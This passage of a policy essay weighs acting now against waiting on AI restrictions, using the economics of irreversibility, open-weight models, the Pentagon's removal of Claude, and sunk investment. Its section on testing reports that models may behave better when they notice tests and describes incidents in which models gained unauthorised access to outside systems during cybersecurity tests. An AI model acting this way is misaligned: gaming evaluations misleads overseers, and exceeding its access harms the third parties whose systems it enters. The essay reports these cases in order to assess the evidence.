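The first term is the benefit of deciding with better information. The second is the loss from ending up with no policy, which is nearly six times as large per unit of probability. The two balance when q is about 0.85, which is equivalent to about a 1.6 percent chance of losing the power each year for ten years. The legislature in the previous section's example has a q of 0.48, well below that, so waiting is worth $0.28 billion and acting now is worth $0.5 billion.

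The table gives the break-even point for each of Pindyck's cases and for another in which the answer comes sooner. The values of acting and waiting are in billions of dollars.

| Case | Acting now | Waiting, if q = 1 | Break-even q | Yearly rate of losing the power at break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.85 | 1.6% |
| Slower decay (1%) | 1.00 | 0.84 | None, acting now wins | – |
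| Wider uncertainty ($0 or $40) | 0.50 | 1.01 | 0.50 | 7% |
| Slower decay and wider uncertainty | 1.00 | 1.34 | 0.75 | 2.9% |
| Original figures, answer in three years | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 15% |

The wider the uncertainty about damage, the greater the risk of losing the power to act at which waiting is still worthwhile. If damage could be $0 or $40 a ton, the government can justify waiting even with only a slightly better than even chance of being able to act later. A short wait is also easier to justify, because the government has less time to lose that power and benefits from the information sooner.

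The good news principle no longer holds when q is below 1. A government that learns of high damage but can't respond is left with new emissions that an early policy would have prevented. In the original case, it is $1.64 billion worse off than if it had acted at once, and that loss grows with the damage. The worst case therefore matters again, and it matters more as the government's chance of being able to act falls.

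Only the value of q in the high-harm future matters, because the government would not use its power if the damage proved low. Suppose the government is certain to keep its power if damage is low but has only a 0.8 chance of keeping it if damage is high. It should act now because 0.8 is below the 0.85 threshold, even though its average chance of keeping its power is 0.9.

The value of q may be lowest when harm is high, because the AI systems that do the most damage may be the ones that have spread furthest or made their owners richest. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that decisive evidence about a complex system may arrive only after intervention has become harder or less effective. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, considers the release of catastrophically dangerous models almost impossible to reverse, though he thinks governments could still reverse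 the growth of AI companies' political influence. But severe harm also moves legislators to act, so a disaster could make a restriction more likely to pass while the spread of the technology makes it harder to enforce. The model doesn't show which effect is larger.

The power to restrict may also become more expensive to use before it disappears. In the original case, waiting loses its whole advantage if the policy will cost $2.26 billion in ten years instead of $2.0 billion, even if the government is sure to be able to act then. With the wider uncertainty, waiting loses its advantage only when the cost reaches about $3.5 billion.

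None of this supports acting now unless the policy passes a cost-benefit test today. Suppose the policy costs $3.0 billion. Acting now then loses $0.5 billion on average, while waiting is worth $0.25 billion if the government is sure to keep its power. A lower q reduces the value of waiting towards zero, but never makes it worse than acting now. People who argue that the window for restricting AI is closing must therefore also show that the restriction's expected benefits exceed its costs. Opponents of AI rules often dispute this, so they can accept that q is falling and still reject the restriction.

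### Lifting the policy and recovering its cost

So far, none of the policy's cost could be recovered. Pindyck also considers a government that adopts the policy now and can lift it after ten years, recovering a share φ of the $2.0 billion cost. Lifting it makes sense only if damage proves low and the recovered money exceeds the $1.25 billion of damage that new emissions would cause, so φ must be above 0.625.

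The possibility of lifting the policy makes acting early less risky. When φ is 0.9, acting now beats waiting by $0.098 billion, even if the government is certain to keep its power to act later. Acting now and waiting are equally good when φ is about 0.75. Above that value, the government should adopt the policy now and correct it later, as Collingridge would have advised.

Pindyck notes that a cost may be recoverable because it is a stream of payments that the government can stop, so a φ of 0.75 does not require anyone to refund three-quarters of the money already spent. Suppose the policy costs $80 million a year forever, which at 4 percent has a present value of $2.0 billion. Lifting it after ten years gets back none of the $800 million already paid, but it avoids future payments worth $2.0 billion at that date, so φ is 1. If firms sink less than about a quarter of the total cost on the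 first day and the rest is a steady stream of this kind, acting now is better than waiting.

For an AI restriction, φ will be high if the main cost is sales a company loses each year, and low if the company has to rebuild its data centres at the start. Lost sales can also cause permanent losses, such as a research team breaking up, and φ should be lower if those losses are large.

A high φ helps only if lawmakers lift the policy when they should. Suppose φ is 0.9, lawmakers who find that damage is low lift the policy with probability p, and they are certain to be able to act later. Waiting is then better when p is below about 0.47. It may therefore be worth postponing a statute that nobody can repeal, even though repeal would recover most of its cost. Pindyck thinks repeal is often unrealistic because changing an existing policy is politically difficult. But he says the same of adopting a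 new one, and that difficulty lowers q. If lawmakers are equally unreliable at both tasks, so that p equals q, acting now is better at every value of p when φ is 0.9.

### When better information later means less caution now

Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, showed that the irreversibility effect, though intuitive, does not always hold. Epstein compares two people with the same doubts today, one of whom will learn more than the other before the next decision. The effect does hold for an all-or-nothing choice in which one option is permanent. It also holds when a planner is deciding how much farmland to pave for highways: the planner should pave less if better information is coming.

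The prospect of better information about investment returns can lead a person to save less now, even though spending is irreversible in the sense that the money can't be invested later. The information gives them a reason to save more, because they will be able to invest the money better. But it also makes any given amount of savings more useful, so they can afford to spend more today. In Epstein's model, the result depends on the saver's relative risk aversion, a measure of how strongly people dislike risks to a given share of their wealth. The saver puts more aside if it is below 1 and spends more if it is above 1.

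In *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning* (1997), Ulph and Ulph found that even the simplest model of global warming does not meet Epstein's conditions for the irreversibility effect or for its opposite. They then added learning to an existing empirical model of the climate. They found that, for most parameter values, governments that expect to learn more about the damage should cut emissions less today than those that expect to learn nothing.

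In models like theirs, emissions are irreversible because they can't fall below zero, so a government can't undo past emissions overnight. That limit affects today's decision only if a later government might want negative emissions. Pommeret and Prieur report that this never happened in simulations by the economist Charles Kolstad. A government that learned the damage was high could respond by cutting future emissions.

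The equivalent limit could be much more important for published AI models. If a government discovers that a published model is dangerous, stopping new releases will not be enough, and it will want to remove the copies people already have. The climate result is therefore weak evidence against caution about publication. It is more relevant to harms that stop when use stops, such as biased screening of job applicants by a system a company runs on its own servers.

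Economists still disagree about how often the irreversibility effect fails. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, argue that it holds much more widely than Epstein's paper suggests. They show that several conditions thought to be necessary are only sufficient, so the effect can hold without them. They think the remaining exceptions are special cases that are probably unimportant in practice. But *Preferences Yielding the "Precautionary Effect"* (2009) finds that only a restricted class of preferences guarantees more caution whatever the new information is.

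The climate evidence is just as divided. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) interprets the empirical literature as favouring early action, because lasting damage usually outweighs the value of waiting when the models use realistic figures. In its simplest example, the benefit of waiting is proportional to how much new evidence reduces uncertainty, and a large enough penalty for irreversible damage cancels that benefit. That is the opposite of what Ulph and Ulph found for most of their parameter values. Neither advocates of early AI restrictions nor their opponents can assume that the promise of better evidence always supports their position.

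### From pollution to AI

AI has no obvious equivalent of Pindyck's decay rate, which decided the result in his original case. The files of a published model do not decay, which suggests a rate of zero. But the model may become less dangerous as people fix the weaknesses it could exploit, or more dangerous as people find new uses for it. Two analysts who agree about everything else could recommend opposite policies because one expects defences to improve faster.

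The government in Pindyck's model, like the firm in his widget example, learns simply by waiting. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) also models learning by doing, in which people learn about a technology by using it more widely. If the technology is dangerous, that wider use may spread it irreversibly. A restriction could slow learning by doing without affecting learning by waiting.

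*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) contrasts the usual environmental models, in which the chance of catastrophe depends on a single stock such as accumulated pollution, with a model of AI that adds a second stock, safety knowledge. This knowledge reduces the danger, but researchers build it with the same computing power that companies use to make AI more capable. So while Pindyck's factories emit a steady 300,000 tons a year, ten years of delay could leave AI safer or more dangerous, depending on how companies divide that power.

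The hardest number to supply may be the probability of high damage. Pindyck gives both outcomes a probability of one half and assumes that the government knows this. Informed people's estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe differ by large factors, and ten years may not settle the disagreement. *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck, 1998) reports little sign that uncertainty about the costs of global warming or species extinction was being resolved. If uncertainty about AI is equally persistent, the government will learn much less from waiting than it does in Pindyck's model, at the same cost.

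Option value may also matter less than ordinary estimates of costs and benefits. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* describes a study of tropical forests in Costa Rica by Bulte and colleagues. Uncertainty about the forests' value justified preserving more of them, but this adjustment mattered considerably less than questions such as how to count benefits to people in other countries. Similarly, in Pindyck's original case, the option to wait improves the result by $0.087 billion, while a 10 percent error in the estimate of expected damage changes the value of acting now by $0.25 billion.

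## Whether waiting produces the missing knowledge

In Pindyck's model, the government learns in year ten how much damage the pollution does, regardless of what policy it chose before then. Very little information about AI will arrive on a fixed schedule like this. Whether people learn anything useful at all, and learn it before grave irreversible harm occurs, depends on how they would find it out.

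A legislature can learn some facts just by waiting. In three years it will see how courts apply old laws to AI, and how countries that regulated early have fared. Other facts have to be researched. Nobody will learn whether a model can help an amateur make a dangerous virus until someone designs a test, gets access to the model and pays for the work. And some facts emerge only through use, such as how well children write after years of doing their homework with a chatbot.

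If the answer will come with time whether or not people use the technology, a government can restrict it first without losing knowledge. Most restrictions let research continue, though a halt in development would leave researchers with only older models to study. But if the harm can be discovered only through use, a ban prevents the government from learning about it, while allowing use exposes some people to the harm before anyone knows about it.

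Economists have modelled how fast society should adopt AI, and reached different conclusions under different assumptions about learning. In their papers, "delay" means holding back the technology, as an early restriction would, not delaying the restriction.

### If knowledge comes with time

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, imagine an economy with many sectors. Each can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, an event they call a disaster. Three numbers describe the danger:

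- μ is the current belief that a disaster will ever happen.
- λ is the rate at which it arrives if it is going to happen. A λ of 0.05 a year means an average wait of 20 years.
- η is the probability that a sector already using the new technology when the disaster strikes cannot switch back. For that sector, a high η means a low chance of acting later.

Each year without a disaster is slight evidence against one, so society's belief in a disaster, μ, falls at the rate λμ(1 − μ). If μ starts at 20 percent and λ is 0.05, μ drops to about 8 percent after 20 years without a disaster and about 3 percent after 40.

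A sector should adopt the new technology once the extra output it gains this year exceeds the expected loss from getting stuck with it. In symbols, it should adopt when

αQ_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O ÷ (ρ − g_O) + (δ − α)Q_N ÷ (ρ − g_N)]

Q_O is the sector's yearly output with the old technology, and αQ_N is its yearly output with the new one. After a disaster, the new technology causes δQ_N of damage a year. The old technology improves at rate g_O and the new one at rate g_N, and ρ is the discount rate. The first term in the brackets is the value of all future output the old technology would have produced. The second is the value of all future damage, minus the value of what the new technology still produces.

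Suppose a sector produces 100 a year with the old technology and could produce 130 with the new one. A disaster would cause damage of 390 a year. The old technology improves by 2 percent a year, the new one by 2.6 percent, and the discount rate is 4 percent. Being stuck with the new technology after a disaster would cost about 23,600 in present value. With μ at 20 percent, λ at 0.05 and η at one half, the chance of that happening is 0.5 percent a year. The expected loss from adopting is therefore 118 a year, compared with a gain of 30, so the sector should wait. At these output levels, it should adopt only when μ has fallen to about 5 percent.

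If the new technology improves by 3.8 percent a year, the gain this year is still 30, but the expected loss rises to 675. This illustrates the paper's result that when the potential damage is large, society should eventually adopt a faster-improving technology more slowly. One reason is that a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it. The other is that most of the benefits of a fast-growing technology lie far in the future, so a short delay loses little of their total value.

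The paper's example uses these rates and damages of between one and five times a sector's output. The two technologies start out equally good. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8 percent. But solving the condition year by year shows that the first sectors should adopt the faster-improving technology after about 9 years and the slower one only after 18, with the order reversing a few years later. The faster one is adopted first because it soon becomes much better than the technology it replaces.

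These dates are sensitive to the assumptions behind them. If the new technology started out more than 25 percent better than the old one, the safest sectors should adopt it at once. The 60-year figure also depends heavily on a growth rate only 0.2 percentage points below the discount rate, which makes permanent damage count as much as 500 years of damage at today's level. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) show in their *Online Appendix* that the surprising result disappears if damage does not grow with capability, in which case faster improvement justifies faster adoption. Their assumption that damage does grow with capability fits cyberattacks and disinformation, which get worse as the tools get better, but it fits biased hiring systems less well, since a better version might well be less biased.

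The most important assumption in the argument for waiting is that learning does not depend on how many sectors use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman make this assumption for simplicity, and defend it by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. If they are right, a government can hold the technology back, learn just as much about it, and expose fewer sectors if it proves harmful.

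In this model, the first evidence of danger is the disaster itself. Slow adoption gives no earlier warning, but it helps because fewer sectors are stuck with the technology when the disaster strikes. A government that leaves the technology unrestricted and plans to restrict it once the evidence arrives would be acting after the disaster, when half of the sectors using the technology could not give it up.

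### If use produces the evidence

Gans argues that the case for holding AI back depends on this assumption about learning. In his two-period model, AI brings a benefit b in each period if the whole economy uses it, and proportionally less if only part does. With probability μ, it is also harmful and does damage d, which is larger than b. Unlike Acemoglu and Lensman, Gans makes the chance of discovering the harm equal to the share of the economy that uses AI in the first period, so nobody can discover the harm if nobody uses AI.

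Suppose b is 1, d is 4, and a benefit in the second period counts for 0.9 of one today. A government that expected to learn nothing would adopt AI only if μ were below 25 percent. Take one that puts μ at 30 percent. If it can withdraw AI after the first period, it should adopt AI everywhere at once. It expects to lose 0.2 in the first period, but it will then know whether AI is harmful, and the 70 percent chance of a harmless second period is worth 0.63 today. With β for the weight on the second period, full adoption is worthwhile whenever

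μ < (1 + β)b ÷ (d + βb)

which is about 39 percent here. (Gans's January 2024 manuscript prints a minus sign in the denominator, but its own expected payoff gives a plus. The figures below also come from the payoffs.)

If adoption is irreversible, a government with the same 30 percent belief should not adopt AI at all. Between these extremes, the model supports a partial rollout. A government that puts μ at 20 percent would adopt AI everywhere if it expected to learn nothing, but the prospect of learning means it should start with about 69 percent of the economy. One that puts μ at 28 percent would adopt nothing if it expected to learn nothing, but should start with about 42 percent in order to learn. The table shows how the prospect of learning changes first-period adoption in each of Gans's cases, where an optimist is a government that would adopt AI if it expected to learn nothing.

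| How harm comes to light | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Through use | Adopt faster | Optimists adopt more slowly, pessimists may adopt faster |
| Through time or laboratory work | No change | Optimists adopt more slowly, pessimists do not change |

Like Acemoglu and Lensman, Gans finds reasons for caution when time or laboratory work brings the knowledge and adoption is hard to reverse. He differs from them most when only use reveals the harm and a government can undo that use. His result supports leaving AI unrestricted for now only if the government could withdraw it later and would do so. If the government is unlikely to act later, adoption is closer to irreversible, whatever the technology.

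The type of harm determines which row of the table applies. Gans thinks laboratory work is informative when laboratory conditions resemble those outside, as with drugs and building materials, but less informative when the harm depends on how people respond. A new social media algorithm may look harmless in a short trial but still change how people behave once everyone uses it. Similarly, AI in schools may demotivate pupils at first but offer them better ways to learn later.

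### A limited rollout or a general wait

Neither model supports treating every use of AI alike. Because companies bear only part of the damage they cause, Acemoglu and Lensman expect them to adopt AI too early, and sometimes to start with the wrong sectors. Social media platforms, for example, might profit from a flood of disinformation even if it were disastrous for democracy. Officials could correct this with a tax on each sector if they knew the damage in each. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that some version of a cruder policy, which leaves low-damage sectors free to adopt AI and bars the others until a set date, always does better than no regulation. The low-damage sectors go first because less is at stake there, not because anyone will learn from them. Officials must therefore know in advance which sectors are dangerous, and for some AI risks that is the knowledge they lack.

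In Gans's model, a limited rollout provides information about harm, but the optimal rollouts are large. This is because the model assumes that the chance of discovery is proportional to use, so a trial on 1 percent of the economy would have only a 1 percent chance of revealing the harm. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans (2024) nevertheless recommends small-scale experiments instead of a pause, while the damage can still be limited. This advice makes sense if a small trial reveals much more than its size suggests.

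In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) model the chance of learning about a harm as the share of the necessary test population that gets access, raised to a power below one. If a full test would need the whole population and the power is 0.5, releasing a system to 1 percent of people gives a 10 percent chance of learning. If the power is 0.1, the chance is 63 percent. A low power is plausible for a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, since a few thousand users would soon encounter bad advice. It is much less plausible for political polarisation, which may appear only when most voters use the same systems.

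Guerreiro and colleagues recommend that the regulator first either allow a full release or require a trial on a limited group, and then use the results to approve the system or withdraw it. They prefer this to a tax on expected harm because developers may be more optimistic than the rest of society, and officials cannot observe what developers believe. Such trials already exist in finance and for self-driving cars. They also cite Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave a limited group access to its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 to learn about its risks before a wider release.

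A limited release keeps more choices open than either a ban or a free market, as long as the company runs the model on its own servers and does not distribute the model's files.

### What testing has revealed about AI, and when

In an interview that Guerreiro and colleagues quote, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that the only way to deal with AI's hard-to-imagine long-term risks is to "ship product and learn". Anthropic's recent record gives some idea of how much companies and outsiders learn, and how soon. The company publishes assessments of its models' risks, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, has reviewed several of these assessments.

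In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the company had not adequately supported this conclusion. Most of the tests of how well a model could work alone were too easy for the newest one, so the judgment rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. More reassuring evidence arrived only after the model's release, according to METR (2026), which was too late to inform the decision to release it.

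The August 2026 assessment covered misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed it for METR that October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was low, as Anthropic had said, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, but made no redactions.

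Their doubt about detection weakens the idea that finding no danger is evidence of safety. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a model is dangerous, and the model then passes a safety test. If the test would catch 90 percent of dangerous models, the government's estimate should fall to about 2 percent. If it would catch only 30 percent, the estimate should fall to 15 percent, and if it can't catch any, the estimate should stay at 20 percent. Years of clean results from weak tests would therefore justify much less confidence than years without a disaster do in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, where a disaster is impossible to miss.

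Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists related limitations. Models may notice tests more often than the company believes, and may behave better when they do. Their relevant abilities and tendencies may also change suddenly as developers train larger models. In that case, a clean record for this year's models would be poor evidence about next year's. METR accepted the reassurance that the models were not yet capable enough, but that will also stop being true as they improve.

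Evidence can also go unread. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth incident, from January, which the company's first search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed. Staff found the missing transcripts in August while collecting material for METR, so the evidence had existed for about seven months before anyone recognised it. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

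This episode gives some support to people who favour waiting. The problems appeared in testing, as four contained incidents rather than a catastrophe, and one of the models involved was not yet in public use. The company also told those affected. But outside scrutiny helped reveal the last incident, and a government that only waits does not provide that scrutiny.

Evidence inside a company also doesn't automatically reach a legislature. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR extensive access to confidential data on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind them to avoid helping competitors. Lawmakers who wait for better information may therefore be unable to read it even when it exists.

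METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The review came sixteen weeks after that date, which is quick for an outside review and very quick for a legislature, but a warning that late leaves little time to prepare.

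### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls the general problem an "evidence dilemma". Measures based on weak evidence may turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for strong evidence may leave society unprepared. Like the Collingridge dilemma, this concept describes the difficulty but doesn't specify when to act.

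Some participants in the debate want to require a high standard of proof before regulating, which they call evidence-based policy. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) objects that too high a standard leads governments to systematically neglect certain risks. Harms that are easy to count will meet the standard long before harms that are rare, new or hard to measure, even if the harder-to-prove harms are worse. The paper also points out that defenders of tobacco around 1965 and of fossil fuels around 1985 used the same language to delay regulation.

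The history of tobacco and fossil fuels is a warning about motives more than about missing knowledge. The US Surgeon General had already concluded in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer, so waiting longer would not have supplied the decisive fact, but opponents of regulation could still ask for more evidence. The history is also selective, because the alarm proved justified in both cases. Someone who collected false alarms could make demands for strong evidence look wise.

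Casper and colleagues have a more useful proposal, which doesn't depend on the analogy. They argue that governments that want evidence-based policy should start with rules that help people identify, study and debate the risks. They list 15 such goals and find that Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea, the UK and the United States could all do substantially more to pursue them. Such rules, including reporting duties, answer the complaint that a government is legislating in ignorance, because they are meant to reduce that ignorance. They also do much less harm than a ban if the risk turns out to be small.

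Libertarian critics might reply that even these rules can be hard to repeal, and that small companies would struggle with the paperwork. But those are weak reasons to reject all of these rules while also arguing that governments should wait for better information, because someone has to do the research and collect the evidence that companies hold.

More evidence will not always produce agreement. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) proposes that one of the largest machine-learning conferences build consensus. That could help where researchers disagree because they have read different studies. It would help less where the evidence is ambiguous. Much of Anthropic's evidence on the speed of its own research had several plausible interpretations, and both METR and Anthropic's researchers remained very uncertain about how to combine it.

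## How use, investment and lobbying weaken the power to restrict

Better evidence about AI helps a legislature only if it can still act on that evidence. Delay can lower *q*, the chance of acting later, so that a later legislature may want to stop a harm and fail. Delay can also increase what society as a whole gives up under a restriction, until a ban that would have been worthwhile this year is not worthwhile three years later. The legislature may then be able to stop the harm but be right not to. People in AI policy often describe both problems as a closing window, although the two need different remedies.

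### Models that anyone can download

An AI model's weights are the files of numbers that store what it has learned. A government can order a company to change or switch off a model that runs on the company's own servers, but once the company publishes the weights, the government cannot recall the copies that others have downloaded.

There is little time before this happens. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Sebastian Raschka, 2026) calculates from benchmark scores that the best downloadable model on 3 December 2026, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by the research group Epoch AI (2026), reports a longer gap for cybersecurity. Benchmark scores are an imperfect guide to danger, so the gap for any particular harmful skill could be longer or shorter.

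Suppose tests show in January that a new closed model can help amateurs break into hospital networks, and that lawmakers need 18 months to pass a law and set up enforcement. If downloadable models trail closed ones by six months, a comparable model will have been available to download for a year by the time the law takes effect. The law will still bind companies that sell access to such models, but it will do little to stop people who already have a copy from using it.

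Banning publication earlier would help only if the ban covered whoever publishes the best model. By Raschka's figures, the best American downloadable model was about six months behind the closed ones, while Kimi, a Chinese model, was about three months behind. An American ban on publishing weights would not have widened that three-month gap, because it would not have covered Kimi. It would also have denied outside researchers a chance to study American models directly.

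Once a model's weights are published, a legislature permanently loses the power to withdraw abilities that people can already download. This lowers *q* without making the restriction any less desirable. But the largest models need expensive hardware, so most people use them through a company that a government can regulate. A legislature can also still restrict later models whose weights have not been published.

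### What people build around a system

Most users rely on a company's system without ever downloading a model. They connect the system to their records, train their staff on it and write other software that depends on it. If a government then restricts the system, they have to redo that work, which is a real loss to society. They may also resist the restriction.

Technologies become harder to replace partly because research concentrates on whichever one is ahead. Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, gives the example of light-water nuclear reactors. Heavy-water reactors at first had lower running costs and were probably safer, but the US Navy chose light water for its submarines. Private companies followed, and the other designs fell behind. Petrol cars pulled ahead of electric ones in a similar way, and drivers took many decades to start switching back in large numbers.

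Gans also gives two examples of late restrictions that succeeded. Freon in refrigerators damaged the ozone layer, and leaded petrol poisoned people. Both were in wide use when governments forced a change to substitutes that were more expensive at the time. The rules encouraged scientists to improve the substitutes and then encouraged people to adopt them. So wide use doesn't always defeat a restriction, and how expensive a late restriction is depends partly on whether anyone has worked on an alternative.

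Delay can also weaken the case for a restriction by making the technology better. In Gans's model, each successful round of research adds a fixed amount to a technology's quality, while the harm it might do stays the same size. If each round adds 10 and the harm is 15, a technology that turns out to be harmful is not worth using after one success but is worth using after two. This gives a government a reason to put more research into the leading technology instead of spreading the money across alternatives. The conclusion is much less comforting if the harm grows with the technology's abilities, as Acemoglu and Lensman assume.

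#### The Pentagon and Claude

In 2026 a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic became a rough test of how hard it is to remove an AI system that people rely on. Anthropic had announced a $200 million defence contract in July 2025, and its model Claude became the first that the military approved for classified networks. The company wanted contract terms that would bar the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and in fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful purpose. On 3 March, after talks failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and gave the department six months to stop using its products.

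Before the order, sources said that replacing Claude on classified networks could take three months or longer (Defense One, *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic’s AI tools*, 2026). After the order, Joe Saunders, the head of a software contractor, said that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months (Air Force Times, 2026). Palantir had used Claude's coding tool to build parts of Maven, the software it supplies to the military for intelligence analysis and targeting, and would have to rebuild them. Some staff were "slow-rolling" the change, and the chief information officer of one federal agency planned to do the same in the hope of a settlement. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that its leaders had a "whoa moment" when they realised how dependent they might be on one supplier (Fortune, 2026).

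The removal took about seven months. On 10 September, Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other models and that the Maven work had moved months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). A federal appeals court upheld the blacklisting on 25 September (Reuters, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*). The department had planned to finish by the end of August but missed that date because Claude was built into several systems. It had stopped using Anthropic's products by 5 October, according to a BBC report summarised in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026).

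People's accounts of the cost of replacing Claude tend to follow their interests. Contractors who predicted a long and expensive change had built systems on Claude or would be paid to certify the next ones. Palantir's technology chief, who said in Stan (2026), *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*, that the replacement had no operational impact, had a customer to reassure. The dates of the replacement are better evidence than either account, and they suggest that predictions of lock-in can be too pessimistic.

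They are evidence about an easy case, though. The Pentagon replaced Claude with models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, so it gave up a supplier but kept the technology. A ban on using AI for intelligence analysis would have left it with nothing comparable to switch to. In March some staff were already doing tasks by hand in Excel that they had used Claude for. The order also came from the top of a hierarchy in which, as one official put it, "no one wants to end their career over this". A legislature that restricts AI in hospitals, banks and schools would face thousands of organisations that can sue, lobby or quietly ignore the rules.

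Michael concluded that the military should use several models at once. Having several suppliers makes it easier to drop one that misbehaves or falls behind, but it doesn't make the military less dependent on AI, and a department with three suppliers may well use more AI than a department with one.

### Money already spent

A restriction can become unjustified even if nobody resists it. Suppose a data centre would cost 100 to build and yield 110 in benefits, and using it would do 50 of harm to other people. If the government bans that use before construction, society forgoes a net gain of 10 and avoids 50 of harm, so the ban is justified. After construction, a ban can't recover the 100 already spent. It would forgo the full 110 in benefits to avoid the same 50 of harm, so the government should leave the data centre running.

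In between, the cost of a ban is 110 minus whatever remains to be spent:

| Spent so far | Still to spend | Cost of a ban to society | Is a ban worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | Yes |
| 30 | 70 | 40 | Yes |
| 50 | 50 | 60 | No |
| 100 | 0 | 110 | No |

The ban is no longer worthwhile once 40 has been spent, even though the government still has the power to impose it. *q* therefore stays at 1 at every stage.

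Now suppose the harm is equally likely to be 50 or zero, and that we will find out which in a year. If the company builds now, society can expect to lose 15, because the net gain is 10 before counting the harm and the average harm is 25. Finding out later won't help, since the government would let a finished data centre run even after bad news. A permanent ban gives zero. The best policy is to delay construction for a year and allow it only if the news is good, which is worth 5 on average, ignoring interest. Waiting for information is therefore valuable here only if construction is delayed too.

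Three features of real data centres can make a late ban cheaper than in this example. First, the computers can often do other work. If permitted work would be worth 70, banning the harmful use costs only 40, and the ban is worthwhile even after construction. Second, chips wear out or become outdated in a few years, so most of the 110 may already have been gained when the ban takes effect, and buying the next set of chips is a new decision. Third, a limit on building more data centres, or on training larger models, mostly affects money not yet spent.

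The size of the harm matters more than any of these. If the harm were 200, the ban would be right at every stage. Sunk investment can therefore protect an AI use that does moderate damage, such as wasting pupils' time or flooding the internet with rubbish, but it is a poor reason to tolerate a serious risk of catastrophe.

#### Losses that are not costs to society

A ban can cost the data centre's owner much more than it costs society. Suppose the owner loses 110, but customers move to an older service, whose owners earn an extra 60. That 60 is a transfer from one company's shareholders to another's, so society loses only 50. Cost-benefit analysis should count the loss as 50, but the owner will lobby to avoid losing 110.

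The same mistake is easy to make on a larger scale with share prices. If a restriction wipes $1 trillion off the value of AI companies, part of that loss is useful output that nobody will produce, and part is profit that will go to customers or competitors instead. The whole trillion may matter politically, because the people who lost it know they did.

A company can also invest to make a ban less attractive. Suppose it would normally build a data centre in two years, but the legislature has promised to vote on a ban next year. Rushing construction would add 5 to the cost. The company should rush, since it will still earn 5 instead of risking everything on the vote, and a sensible legislature will spare the data centre once it exists. The promise to decide later therefore prompts the investment that settles the decision. The legislature could announce in advance that it will ignore any money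 spent from now on, but the company has no reason to believe this, because a ban would then cause a loss of 110 to prevent a harm of 50.

#### How much the industry has committed

Investment in AI is now large enough for these effects to matter. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent over $210 billion on data centres and other capital in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier. They expect to spend $720 to $740 billion for the full year. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) gives a total of up to $828 billion for five companies.

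Future commitments are even larger. Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle have committed more than $3 trillion to data centres, leases and energy, according to Bloomberg figures in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026). Alphabet accounts for over $1 trillion, nearly eight times its figure a year earlier, and Meta for over $800 billion. Slightly less than half of Meta's commitment is for data-centre leases that have not yet begun, with terms of up to 30 years (金融界, 2026, *美股科技巨头加码“烧钱”！AI支出承诺超3万亿美元*).

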